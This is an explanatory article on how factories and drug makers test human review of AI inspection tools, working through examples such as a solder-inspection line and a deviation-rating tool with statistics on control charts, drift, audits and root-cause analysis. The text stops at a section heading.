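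Before a process starts, engineers often use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to decide which risks need more protection. For each step, they list the ways it could fail, the effects and causes of each failure, and the checks that should catch it. They then rate three things, usually from 1 to 10: how severe the effect is, how often the failure occurs, and how likely the checks are to miss it. The third is the detection rating, for which a high number is bad. In the traditional method, they multiply the ratings:

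*risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection*

Suppose an AI inspects boards for thin solder and an operator checks only the boards it flags. The AI finds 95% of defective boards, so the operator never sees five of every 100. If the operator also wrongly clears five flagged boards, the line misses 10 in 100. A team that knows a careful operator finds 84% of defective boards might wrongly assume that both check every board, and calculate a miss rate of 5% × 16% = 0.8%. If it rates thin solder 8 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 2 for detection, the risk priority number is 8 × 3 × 2 = 48. If the actual miss rate deserves a detection rating of 6, the number should be 144. A factory that acts only on numbers above 100 would ignore the risk because the team counted an operator check that the boards passed by the AI never receive.

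The detection rating should come from the measured performance of the operator and the AI together. The factory can measure this by planting defective boards during normal production and counting how many reach release. It needs a separate count for each type of fault, since an AI that finds 95% of defects overall may find a much smaller share of thin-solder defects. It should repeat the test after any change to the model, the threshold or the operator's workload.

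*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems (2026)* lists automation bias and unclear escalation paths among the conditions that affect whether people detect and contain technical failures. Testing the whole line captures the effects of these conditions, so nobody has to guess their size. Such guessing is a known weakness of FMEA, and *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering (2025)* reviews attempts to make its severity, occurrence and detection ratings less subjective. It lists inconsistent ratings among the limitations of using language models for this.

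Europe's draft Annex 22 would require a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so a plant would have to know how well its people did the job before. But the consultant Sachin Bhandari says in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* that companies are much more used to testing software than to proving that their reviewers are consistent.

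FMEA can also help decide where to spend the operator's time. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable (2026)* warns that reviewers without priorities spend as much effort on minor anomalies as on critical failures, and it uses an adapted FMEA to send the most severe cases to people. The board line could set a wide undecided band for a contact that might overheat and a narrow one for a crooked label.

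### What the reviewer needs

None of these arrangements works if the reviewer cannot do the job. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that poor design can give people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to do it. To monitor an AI, they say, people need to have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, people need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that is feasible at that moment.

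The shift plan has to include the operator's 49 minutes. If a dirty lens triples the number of flags one morning, the extra boards should wait for review, even if that delays a shipment. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the medical experts moved on average about halfway from their own estimate to the AI's, and further under time pressure. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* also found that people relied more on the system when they had to hurry, although they did not accept more of its errors. They were still less accurate with the system's help than the system was alone. More time therefore does not guarantee a better review, but Gaube and colleagues note that productivity targets can discourage careful review by rewarding people for accepting AI outputs quickly.

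The reviewer also has to know the product. Some of Herrmann's interviewees imagined a supervisor approving each step the AI proposed for a whole series of machines. Plant operators objected that such a supervisor would lack the experience gained from daily maintenance. Herrmann adds that the monotony of the work could lead the supervisor to trust the AI too much.

An operator who sees only the AI's picture can interpret it differently but cannot discover anything it doesn't show. The board itself, a second camera angle or an electrical test would give the operator independent information. The operator should also see the AI's recent detection rate for each fault type. Schlicker's participants had only the 96% figure from an earlier test, which no longer described the AI they were using.

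Finally, the operator must be able to reject a board and stop the line without first having to convince anyone that the lost output is justified. Herrmann says employees need to know that colleagues and supervisors will appreciate it when they challenge the AI. Managers at the car plant, however, suspected that operators might adjust the warning system to give themselves less work, and considered letting only a few "key users" change it.

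A factory can address both concerns by letting any operator stop the line but allowing only a few named people to change the threshold, under change control. It should also name the person on each shift who decides when the line restarts. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring process with two official overseers, they found a risk that neither would take responsibility.

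## Which errors stay hidden when outputs are reviewed one at a time?

A reviewer with enough time, skill and authority can still approve a long run of wrong decisions if each one looks reasonable by itself. In a November 2026 column for Pharmaceutical Online, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes how this happened at an unnamed European medicines company that had built an AI tool to classify deviations. The tool read the incident description, asked the person reporting it a few questions, and proposed a risk rating and CAPA content. Every rating went to the quality team for approval.

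Then a periodic review compared the ratings by site. At one site, the tool had rated every deviation medium or low. That site packaged medicines, but the tool had been trained on data from a site that made sterile ones. When it didn't find words from that data, such as "sterile", it rated the deviation low or medium. Some of those deviations should have been rated high. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site whose data wasn't used to train it.

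Bhandari gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how many ratings were wrong or whether any patient was at risk. But the fault is ordinary, and simple arithmetic shows why careful approvers could miss it.

### Forty plausible ratings

Suppose 12% of deviations are normally high-risk. A sound tool then gives a medium or low rating 88% of the time, and a tool that never recognises a high risk does so 100% of the time. Either tool could easily have produced any single "medium", so one rating says almost nothing about which tool the company has. Forty in a row are different:

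*chance of 40 ratings without a "high" from a sound tool = 0.88⁴⁰ ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%*

A sound tool would have rated about five of the 40 "high". But if three approvers share the work, each sees only about 13 ratings, and a sound tool would give no "high" in 13 ratings about 19% of the time. Even an approver who remembered every rating would therefore have little reason to suspect the tool.

The company-wide average hides the problem too. If four other sites also have 40 deviations each and the tool works properly there, it rates about 19 of the 200 deviations high, instead of the normal 24. Chance alone would produce a total that low about one time in six. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of monitoring methods, recommends splitting results into subgroups to find failures that the totals conceal. Site is an obvious way to split them, and the draft Annex 22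 from PIC/S mentions it.

Splitting the ratings by site can also raise false suspicion. If only 5% of deviations at a packaging site are actually high-risk, a sound tool would give 40 ratings in a row without a "high" about 13% of the time. Even if high-risk deviations make up the normal 12% at every site, a company with ten sites has a 6% chance of seeing such a run at one or more of them. Someone who also splits the ratings by shift, product and month will eventually find a group that looks odd. The best comparison is probably with the ratings that people at the same site gave before the tool was introduced.

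On the board line, the most useful way to break down the detection rate may be by type of fault. Suppose 90 of the 100 defective boards have missing or misplaced components, and the AI finds them all. The other 10 have thin solder, and it finds 5. The overall detection rate is still 95%, but half the boards with thin solder go to customers without the operator seeing them.

Some errors are rare and follow no pattern. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a study in which clinical summaries written by language models contained invented statements in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%. At those rates, a doctor who reads ten summaries a day would find an invented statement about once every seven days, assuming they recognised it. A hospital that produces 10,000 summaries would file about 147 with inventions and 345 with omissions. The omissions are harder to spot because a summary can contain only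 true statements and still reverse the meaning of the original.

People can also miss a sharp drop in an AI's reliability while they are using it. In Schlicker and colleagues' experiment with heart recordings, only 37.5% of participants said the AI had become less reliable, even when the researchers asked directly whether it had changed. The researchers suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed to notice, using tools that track how common each diagnosis is and how results differ between groups of patients.

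### Charting the whole process

Factories have used control charts since the 1920s to tell a real change in a process from ordinary variation. A chart shows a figure for each day, with limits usually three standard deviations above and below the normal average. A point outside the limits is a reason to investigate. Drug manufacturers use a continuous form of this called ongoing process verification. *Human-in-the-Loop AI Use in Ongoing Process Verification in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Romero-Obon, Rouaz-El-Hajoui and colleagues, 2025) states that it needs data frequent and sensitive enough to reveal small trends.

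On the board line, the AI flags an average of 293 boards a day. If only chance varies the count, its standard deviation is about 17, and control limits set three standard deviations from the average are 242 and 344. A dirty lens that triples the flags would push the count above the upper limit on the first day.

If the AI's detection rate fell moderately, from 95% to 80%, it would still flag about 278 boards a day, well inside the limits. It would take about 70 working days on average for one day's count to fall below the lower limit of 242. By then, about 1,050 additional defective boards would have left the factory.

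A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, finds small lasting changes sooner because it adds up the daily shortfalls:

*new total = old total + (293 − today's flags) − 8, or zero if the result is negative*

The allowance of 8 keeps ordinary variation from building up in the total. With an alarm set at a total of 84, the chart would detect the same loss in about 12 working days, after about 180 additional escapes. Each chart would give a false alarm for too few flags only about once every three or four years. Real lines vary more than this because materials and products change, so they would need wider limits, which would slow detection.

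The limits also depend on how well the factory knows what is normal. *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts* (2025) finds that the limit is set far too low when the calculation ignores uncertainty in the original training data. False alarms also become more frequent as charts are added. One chart with limits at three standard deviations gives a false alarm about every 370 days, but a factory with 20 such charts gets one about every 19 days.

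More basically, a chart of flags doesn't measure errors. If the soldering improved so that only 84 boards a day were defective, the AI would also flag about 278. The engineer would see the same fall in the chart whether the product had improved or the inspection had got worse. If the AI missed 15 more defective boards and flagged 15 more sound ones, the chart would still show 293 flags.

Hospitals have begun to try similar charts. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) monitored two commercial AI products for chest X-rays at two large NHS trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals in England. They made a CUSUM chart for each finding, adjusted for patients' age and sex, and set it to detect a doubling or halving of the odds of a positive result, with about a 5% chance of a false alarm. Most findings stayed stable.

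The researchers used stored X-rays and neither supplier updated its model, so the study provides little evidence of how quickly the charts would catch a real failure. The chart results also cover only one of the two trusts, because the platform kept raw data for 30 days and the researchers extracted the other trust's data too late. A factory whose charts may take 70 days to show a problem needs to keep its records for much longer than 30 days.

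### Changes in what the AI receives

A factory can check for changes in the AI's inputs, which engineers call input drift, without knowing which boards are defective. Drift might come from a dimmer lamp, a new board colour or, at the packaging site, incident reports with a different vocabulary. Comparing those reports with the tool's training data could have revealed the drift before the tool rated anything.

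A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). The software sorts the training data into ten equal groups, for example from the darkest pictures to the brightest, and checks how much of the new data falls into each:

*PSI = sum over the ten groups of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)*

Under a widely used rule, an index value above 0.2 means that the data have drifted. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, tested this rule on income records drawn at random from the same data set every day, so there was no drift. The rule produced false alarms on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 29 days with 100 records, and on fewer than two days with 200.

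The cause is sampling noise. With 50 records, each group should contain five, but chance can easily put two or eight in one of them. Even without drift, the index averages roughly 9 divided by the number of records, or 0.18 for 50 records. For the 40 deviations at the packaging site, the average would be about 0.22, which is already above the alarm level. For 10,000 boards it would be about 0.001, so the index suits the board line much better than the medicines plant.

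Other detectors make the opposite mistake. One almost never raised a false alarm in Singh's experiment but missed nearly all the deliberately introduced drift. The best performer, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, detected the strongest drift on up to 90% of days. Singh also reports that stricter thresholds reduce false alarms but miss more real drift, as theory predicts. The experiment supports this only weakly, because the detailed results list identical false-alarm counts with and without the stricter thresholds.

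When samples are large, such as 10,000 pictures a day, a statistical test will detect a change in brightness too small to matter. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* therefore separates tests of whether the data have changed from measures of how much they have changed, and both would be useful in a factory.

Even a large drift may be harmless. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) calls a shift harmful only if it makes the model perform worse than an accepted level. A new green coating might change every picture without changing the detection rate. The monitor in *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) tracks how well a model's stated probabilities match events, and it can raise an alarm because the match has improved.

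The more dangerous case is a rising error rate with no drift in the inputs. Suppose the customer raises the required solder coverage from 75% to 80%. The pictures look the same, but boards with 77% coverage are now nonconforming, and the AI keeps passing them.

### What overrides and agreement can reveal

Override rates are easy to collect because the software already logs every decision. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, recommends comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. If a reviewer never overrides a machine known to make mistakes, they are not really reviewing its output. On the board line, a perfect operator would override 198 of the 293 flags, or 68%.

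The table shows two reasons the override rate might fall from 68% to 50%, and a third situation in which the rate does not change.

| | Flags | Overrides | Override rate | Sound boards sent for repair | Defective boards cleared |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Perfect operator, current model | 293 | 198 | 68% | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect operator, better model | 190 | 95 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Operator accepts too many flags | 293 | 147 | 50% | 51 | 0 |
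| Operator overrides at random | 293 | 198 | 68% | 64 | 64 |

A reviewer can tell the better model from the less careful operator by the number of flags. But the reviewer can't use the log to distinguish the perfect operator from the one who decides at random, even though the random one lets through 64 defective boards a day. To do that, the reviewer would have to know the true state of some of the boards.

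*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that when reviewers disagree less often, they may have become more compliant. It suggests also monitoring whether they spend longer on complex cases and ask for more information when the stakes are higher. The robot experiment gives reason to doubt review time as a measure on the board line. The paper also acknowledges that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a measure loses value once it becomes a target. For example, operators who know that managers count overrides can make unnecessary ones.

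Luis and colleagues tracked how often four readers at each of two trusts accepted the AI's results on 180 X-rays, spread over ten sessions in three months. Agreement stayed level at one trust and rose at the other, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of growing automation bias. The model didn't change, so model improvements can't explain the rise. However, the study did not measure whether the readers were right to agree. Readers also had to choose a reason from a list to reject a result, and Beck and colleagues' experiment suggests that people avoid such extra steps. With four readers at each trust, one or two people's habits could account for much of the difference.

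Agreement between two human reviewers is useful if they work separately and neither sees the AI's verdict. But the raw percentage flatters them when defects are rare. Suppose two inspectors check the same 1,000 boards, each rejects 10, and they have none of those rejections in common. They agree on 980 boards, or 98%. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance:

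*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.98 − 0.9802) ÷ (1 − 0.9802) ≈ −0.01*

A high kappa would not prove that the inspectors were right. Two approvers at the packaging site might have agreed on every rating because each "medium" looked plausible to both.

### Testing reviewers with seeded defects

Unlike override rates, planted boards (also called seeded defects) measure detection directly, but the results are less precise than they look. If an operator finds 42 of 50 planted faults, the detection rate is 84%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 71% to 92%.

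Suppose the same operator finds 37 of 50 planted boards the next month, or 74%. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in five, so it is no reason to call the operator careless. The factory would need about 90 planted boards in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 84% to 66%, the gap between working alone and following the robot.

The test should include boards known to be sound, because an operator who rejected everything would find all 50 faults. Running the test both with and without the AI also helps. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* uses the unaided result to check whether reviewers still have the skill, and results over time to check whether they stay vigilant. If an operator finds 84% of the faults unaided but only 66% with the AI's marks on screen, hiding the marks would probably help more than training the operator to recognise thin solder.

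*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes that missed planted faults could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. A single miss should not trigger any of these, since an operator with a true detection rate of 84% misses about one planted fault in six.

A medicines plant can do the same with deviation reports. It might invent a report about cartons labelled with the wrong strength, attach a "low" rating, and see whether the approver corrects it. The report must look like the others, and the plant must remove it afterwards so that it never enters a real batch record. Running such a report through the tool might also have exposed the fault at the packaging site, because the report describes a serious risk without using the word "sterile".

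But someone has to think of the fault before planting it, so a factory that has never suspected a weakness in thin solder won't test for it.

### Auditing what the AI passed

A random audit can find faults that nobody thought to plant. Random audits become more important when an AI clears items alone, because there is no human verdict to compare with a later one. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* notes that hospitals would lose their usual audits of discrepancies between radiologists, and suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays the AI called normal. Waiting for reports of harm is unlikely to be enough, since people report few incidents involving medical devices.

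Confirming a low defect rate is difficult because it requires checking many items. By Tan's rule of thumb, a factory that wants to be 95% confident that no more than 0.05% of passed boards are defective must check 3 ÷ 0.0005 = 6,000 of them and find no defects. At 100 boards a day, this takes 60 working days. If the inspector detects only 84% of defects, the factory must check about 7,100 boards.

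The board line would probably fail this audit. Its AI misses 5 defective boards among 9,707, or just over 0.05%. A sample of 6,000 should therefore contain about three, and the chance of finding none is less than 5%. The AI would have to miss only about one board a day to have an even chance of a clean sample. If the audit finds three defective boards, the upper limit rises to about 0.13%, or 13 boards a day.

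A clean audit can also hide a weak subgroup, just as the company-wide average hid the packaging site. If a new type of board makes up 2% of production, the sample of 6,000 will include about 120. Finding no defects among those 120 only puts an upper limit of about 2.5% on that type's defect rate, which is 50 times the limit for all boards. The factory should take additional samples from new products and new suppliers' materials.

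If the supplier installs an update on day 40, the count has to start again. It may be better to do the whole audit in the week after each update, inspecting 1,200 boards a day for five days. At the Siemens workers' pace of five seconds a board, that would take 100 minutes a day.

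## How is a defect investigated when one of the causes is a model?

Charts and audits can show that a factory has started to miss more defects, but finding out why usually takes a root-cause analysis. GMP-Verlag's *What is a root cause?* defines a root cause as the cause, or combination of causes, that a company has to correct to keep a failure from recurring.

Root-cause analysis is one stage of the corrective and preventive action (CAPA) process. The factory first contains the problem by holding back suspect products. It then looks for the cause, corrects it, and later checks whether the correction worked. *A fresh look at an old topic* (2020), a post from the UK medicines regulator, MHRA, lists symptoms of a system that is out of control, including overdue CAPAs, frequent findings of human error, and deviations that companies close early by deferring the root-cause analysis to a later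 CAPA.

### Where the "why" questions stall

Many investigators use the "five whys": they ask why the failure happened, then why that happened, and so on. GMP-Verlag's *Insight at second glance* recommends the method but warns that investigators who stop too early may miss the basic cause. On the board line, the questions might run like this:

1. Why did the customer's machine fail? A capacitor on the board was cracked.
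2. Why did the factory ship the board? The AI passed it.
3. Why did the AI pass it? The model gave it a fault score of 0.38, and the threshold was 0.50.
4. Why did the model give it 0.38? Nobody knows.

At this point the investigator may write "model error" and ask the supplier for a better model. If the AI had flagged the board and the operator had cleared it, the investigator would have stopped at "the operator approved it", and the factory would have retrained the operator.

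It makes sense to treat a finding of "model error" as cautiously as the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP) for medicines treats a finding of human error. The guide, quoted in *The true Effort behind a GMP Deviation*, requires companies to justify a finding of human error and to make sure they have not overlooked a fault in the process, procedure or system. Joos (2020), a Bavarian GMP inspector, describes employees who copy a batch number by hand from a document that is too far away to read easily. Retraining one of them achieves nothing, because that employee or another will make the same mistake again.

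A stalled investigation can usually restart with a testable question. The engineer can ask what was different about this picture and whether the score changes when that difference is removed. To find out whether a colleague would have made the same decision as the operator, the factory can mix the picture in with others and show them to five operators who don't know what happened to the board. If four of them also clear it, retraining the first operator won't help.

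### One cracked capacitor, from complaint to closure

Suppose the complaint arrives on 31 August. Camera 2 photographed the board on 11 August, the AI passed it with a score of 0.38, and the operator's fields read "no person viewed this board". Before anyone knows the cause, the quality manager holds all the boards in the warehouse and warns the customer.

Investigators first check whether the AI made a mistake, since a capacitor can also crack after inspection if someone bends the board. An inspector who hasn't seen the AI's score examines the stored picture and finds a faint line across the capacitor, so the capacitor was already cracked at inspection. FDA, the US medicines regulator, asks for a similar distinction when a laboratory test fails: the fault may lie in the measurement or in the manufacturing. Here the fault lies in both. A separate investigation finds that the tool that snaps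 boards out of their panel bends them next to the capacitor. The factory still has to find out why the inspection missed the crack.

The engineer runs the stored picture through an archived copy of the same model version and gets 0.38 again. This confirms that the factory logged the right model and the right file.

Next, the engineer compares the picture with older ones and sees that camera 2's pictures became brighter on 3 August. According to the maintenance log, a technician replaced a failed lamp with a stronger type that day. The engineer darkens the stored picture to the old level, and the score rises to 0.57. Darkening pictures of sound boards in the same way barely changes their scores. This suggests that the new lamp lowered the score, but darkening a picture only imitates dimmer light and can't restore detail lost to glare.

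So the engineer collects 60 boards with known cracks and photographs each one under both lamps:

| | Flagged under new lamp | Passed under new lamp | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged under old lamp | 32 | 22 | 54 |
| Passed under old lamp | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 33 | 27 | 60 |

The detection rate for cracks falls from 90% to 55%. As a control, the engineer photographs the boards twice under the old lamp, and only two verdicts change. Handling the boards therefore explains little of the drop.

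The process engineer chose the 0.50 threshold using test boards photographed under the old lamp, so the factory had no evidence that it suited the new one. The operator never saw the returned board, but recalls that camera 2's pictures had looked washed out for weeks. The screen had no button for reporting this. The operator also used those pictures to judge flagged boards and may have cleared some cracked ones, so those flagged boards also belong in the investigation.

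The "why" questions can now continue. The model missed the crack because glare from the new lamp obscured it. Nobody had tested the model under that lamp because change control covered software and thresholds but treated lamps as spare parts. The factory had written its list of controlled items when people inspected every board, and people cope well with a brighter lamp. The factory can add lamps to that list, even though nobody has explained what happened inside the model.

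### Finding the other boards

US rules for medicines require manufacturers to investigate an unexplained discrepancy even if they have already distributed the batch. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 211.192 Production record review* (2019) also requires them to extend the investigation to other batches. The same reasoning applies to circuit boards, because whatever hid one crack probably hid others.

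If camera 2 photographs half the boards, it photographed 100,000 in the 20 working days from 3 August. If five of those a day had cracked capacitors, there were 100 defective boards. At 55% detection, the AI passed about 45 of them; under the old lamp it would have passed about 10. The difference is fewer than two flags a day, too small to show on the charts of daily flags. A chart of picture brightness would have shown the change on the first day.

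The engineer should search by brightness as well as by date, because the old lamp may have flickered before it failed, and camera 1 may have a new lamp too. Software can darken the roughly 97,000 pictures that the AI passed and score them again. If 1,500 now score above 0.50, a person can review them in about two hours. This search will miss cracks that the glare hid completely, so the factory should rephotograph the boards still in its warehouse under the old lamp. It can give the customer the serial numbers of the boards already shipped and an estimate of how many are cracked.

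### Replay when the output varies

Replaying a decision is easier with an image classifier than with a language model, which can answer the same prompt differently even at a temperature of zero, when it always picks the likeliest next token (piece of text). Servers process several requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the computer adds numbers, and so how it rounds them. If two tokens are almost tied, the rounding can change which one the model picks and all the text after it. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test of one prompt in five batch settings. Four gave the same output, and the fifth first differed at the 58th token.

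Engineers can prevent a model from giving different outputs for the same input. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab got identical outputs in 1,000 runs, but that doing so reduced the server's throughput by about 61.5%. *BlockLock* (2026) proposes keeping the layout of the calculation constant only for requests that need protection. A plant that rents a model usually depends on the supplier to do either.

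Chains of agents are harder still to investigate, because the investigator must restore every file, database and message as it stood before the step in question. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tried this with 24 saved states of a test environment whose tools failed at random. Copies restored from the same state always agreed, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the random number generator's position in its sequence, and adding it removed every difference. Investigators should therefore compare replays with the original log even when the replays agree.

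How closely a replay must match the original run depends on its purpose. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed the recorded code of 71 failed agent runs. Under the original settings, 42 runs matched on everything Liu and Lu checked, and 68 matched when the random-number generator was reset before each step. Most of the mismatches were differences in printed text, such as the expiry of a login. When Liu and Lu compared only the databases and the final verdict, 66 runs matched under the original settings.

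When outputs vary, a single rerun is weak evidence. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) resamples a step and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. In the medicines plant, for example, one agent missed a temperature log and the next agent classified the deviation as minor. An investigator can run the classification 20 times on the file as the second agent received it, then 20 times with the log added. If "minor" comes up 18 times without the log and 4 times with it, the missing log made a large difference. If "minor" comes up 10 times without the log, a single rerun with the log that gave "major" could easily have been luck.

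### Naming the agent and the step automatically

An investigator with hundreds of messages to check would like software to find the one that caused the failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) started research on this problem, known as automated failure attribution, in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They defined the decisive error as the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed. Three experts labelled 184 failures from 127 agent systems, which took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure of 15–30% of their first labels. The best automatic methods identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

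Newer models do better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simply asked current models for the failing step. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) first traced how the agents had passed work to one another, then gave the model the relevant steps in detail and the rest in outline. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small program on labelled failures. The table gives the results of whichever model or method was best at finding the step.

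| | Failures | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Zhang and colleagues | Short and long runs | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Short runs, about 9 steps | 65.1% | 52.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Long runs | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Luo and colleagues | Short and long runs | 66.3% | 46.7% |
| Luo and colleagues | Very long runs, about 156 steps | 52.3% | 23.6% |
| Duan and colleagues | Errors inserted on purpose | – | 90.9% |
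| Duan and colleagues | Errors that arose naturally | – | 27.1% |

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined the same set of inserted errors and found that the wording often reveals them, so the 90.9% does not show that the problem is nearly solved. In two of the agent systems, a simple classifier that read each step in isolation found 95–100% of the errors. An error's position can also reveal it. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, scored 67–96% on their test sets by always naming the last step as the error.

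For a real deviation, the figures for natural errors and long runs are the better guide. At about one in four, they are too low to establish a cause but may be high enough to direct a search. On a second set of natural failures, the program by Duan and colleagues ranked the right step first in 37% of cases and among its top three in 78%.

A step named as the cause also needs a test, because reading a log can't distinguish a cause from a coincidence. Canale and Soulis (2026) ran such a test in *ReplayRCA* on 62 failures in a simulated retailer's back office. Each of 13 models chose one step and a replacement action, and the original agent continued from there five times. To allow for luck, Canale and Soulis subtracted the success rate when the agent repeated its original action. The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, though its lead over the others could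 be chance. Restarting the agent at a random step without correcting anything succeeded 27.7% of the time.

Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model. When Canale and Soulis asked one model, GPT-6 Luna, to diagnose each failure a second time, it chose the same step as before in 74% of cases, so a plant that uses such a tool should ask it more than once. A successful repair shows only that the failure was avoidable at that step, and the original mistake may have come earlier.

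### Choosing a remedy and checking it

Back on the board line, the factory could respond to the cracked capacitor in several ways:

| Remedy | Effect on cracked boards | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the operator | None on boards the AI passes | The operator finds more planted cracks, and still does months later |
| Retrain the model on pictures taken under the new lamp | May restore detection, but could weaken it for other faults | Results on new boards under both lamps, for every type of fault |
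| Lower camera 2's threshold to 0.35 | AI flags 51 of the 60 test boards | Detection and false alarms on new boards, and how many real faults the operator then clears |
| Refit the old type of lamp and put lamps under change control | AI flags 54 of the 60 test boards | A repeat of the lamp test, steady brightness readings, and a test of the model at the next lamp change |
| Adjust the tool that bends the boards | Fewer boards crack | Less bending, and fewer cracks found with the lamp, model and threshold unchanged |

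Lowering the threshold is the quickest fix. If it raises camera 2's false alarms from 2% to 6% of sound boards, the operator would have about 200 more boards to check each day, which would take about 17 minutes. But only about one in seven of that camera's flags would then be a real fault, down from one in three, and the operator might start to override its flags too readily. It is a reasonable stopgap until the old lamp is back.

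Retraining the model would take longer than refitting the old lamp, and the next unrecorded change of lamp could cause the same problem. Retraining makes more sense if the old lamp is no longer sold. Adjusting the tool is the only remedy that reduces the number of cracks, and it helps regardless of what the AI does, so the factory should adjust the tool as well as refit the old lamp.

The effectiveness check needs new boards. If the engineer chose 0.35 because it did well on the 60 test boards, those same boards will make it look better than it is. Even a result of 54 out of 60 on a new set would be consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 80% to 95%.

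A lack of complaints is much weaker evidence. The 45 missed boards led to one complaint in a month. If that is the usual rate, a month without complaints would occur about 37% of the time even if the remedy had done nothing:

*chance of no complaints in a month = e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37*

Three months without a complaint would occur about 5% of the time, and longer still if customers take a while to notice a fault.

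### When the cause is undetermined

Five of the 60 test boards passed under both lamps. Suppose these boards' scores stay below 0.10 when the engineer changes the brightness, angle and focus. The supplier won't say whether the training pictures included such cracks. The factory should record the cause as undetermined, because the lamp can't explain these misses and tests haven't supported any other suspected cause.

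The same entry is right when the picture or the model no longer exists, when a replay doesn't reproduce the original result, or when correcting the suspected cause changes the result no more than a rerun without the correction. This may happen often with agents. Naagarajan and Streif checked 596 agent failures by replay and confirmed a decisive step in only 66 (11%). In most of the others, the agent had stopped before finishing the task, and no single action had made success impossible. If a form requires one cause for each failure, investigators will often have to guess.

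Under the EU's GMP guide, a company that can't establish the true cause of a defect should consider identifying the most likely cause, and should address it. In the presentation *Handling OOS Investigations*, FDA officer Shah (2023) tells laboratories to discard a failing test result only if they find a clear assignable cause, and otherwise to widen the investigation.

For the five boards, the record should list the explanations the engineer tested and rejected, the most likely remaining one, and the evidence that would reopen the case, such as a description of the training pictures. The factory can add the boards to the test set for every future version of the model. Until a version detects the cracks in them, the factory needs another check for that kind of crack, such as an electrical test.

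## Who is responsible when an AI contributed to the error?

An investigator may have to record a cause as undetermined, but the customer whose machine failed will still ask who is responsible. On the board line, the answer depends on what the customer means by "responsible". One example is the cracked capacitor that the AI passed after a technician had fitted a brighter lamp.

The customer may want to know who caused the miss. The technician did, at least in part, since the AI would probably have flagged the board under the old lamp. Or the customer may be asking whose job it was to prevent the miss, which depends on people's roles. "Responsible" can also describe the person who has to explain and justify what happened, the person who deserves blame, or whoever owes compensation.

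Philosophers make similar distinctions. *Owning Decisions* separates answerability from accountability, by which it means the practice of blaming or punishing people for misconduct. Holding people accountable in this sense is unfair unless they knew what they were doing and had control over it. However, *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* notes that participants in the debate about AI seem to mean different things by "responsibility".

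| | Supplier | Process engineer | Operator | Quality manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped cause the miss | Yes, by training a model that glare could defeat | Yes, by leaving in place a threshold chosen under the old lamp | No, because the AI passed the board | Only by releasing the board with the rest |
| Had a duty to prevent it | State what lighting the model needs | Check that the threshold suits the pictures | Report poor pictures, if there is a way to | Make sure that releases rest on sound evidence |
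| Must answer for it | To the factory, about training and testing | To the manager, about the threshold | To the investigator, about what they saw | To the customer, about the release |
| Deserves blame | If it knew about glare and kept quiet | If they knew about the lamp and did nothing | Hardly, as the screen had no button for reporting | If they ignored signs of trouble |
| Owes compensation | Perhaps to the factory, under their contract | Normally not; the company pays | Normally not | Normally not |

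The technician contributed directly to the miss but probably deserves no blame, because they followed rules that treated lamps as spare parts. The quality manager may also have done nothing wrong, but still has to answer to the customer. If an investigation form has a single box for "person responsible", whoever fills it in will probably confuse contributing to the error, being to blame for it, and having to answer for it.

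### The argument that nobody is responsible

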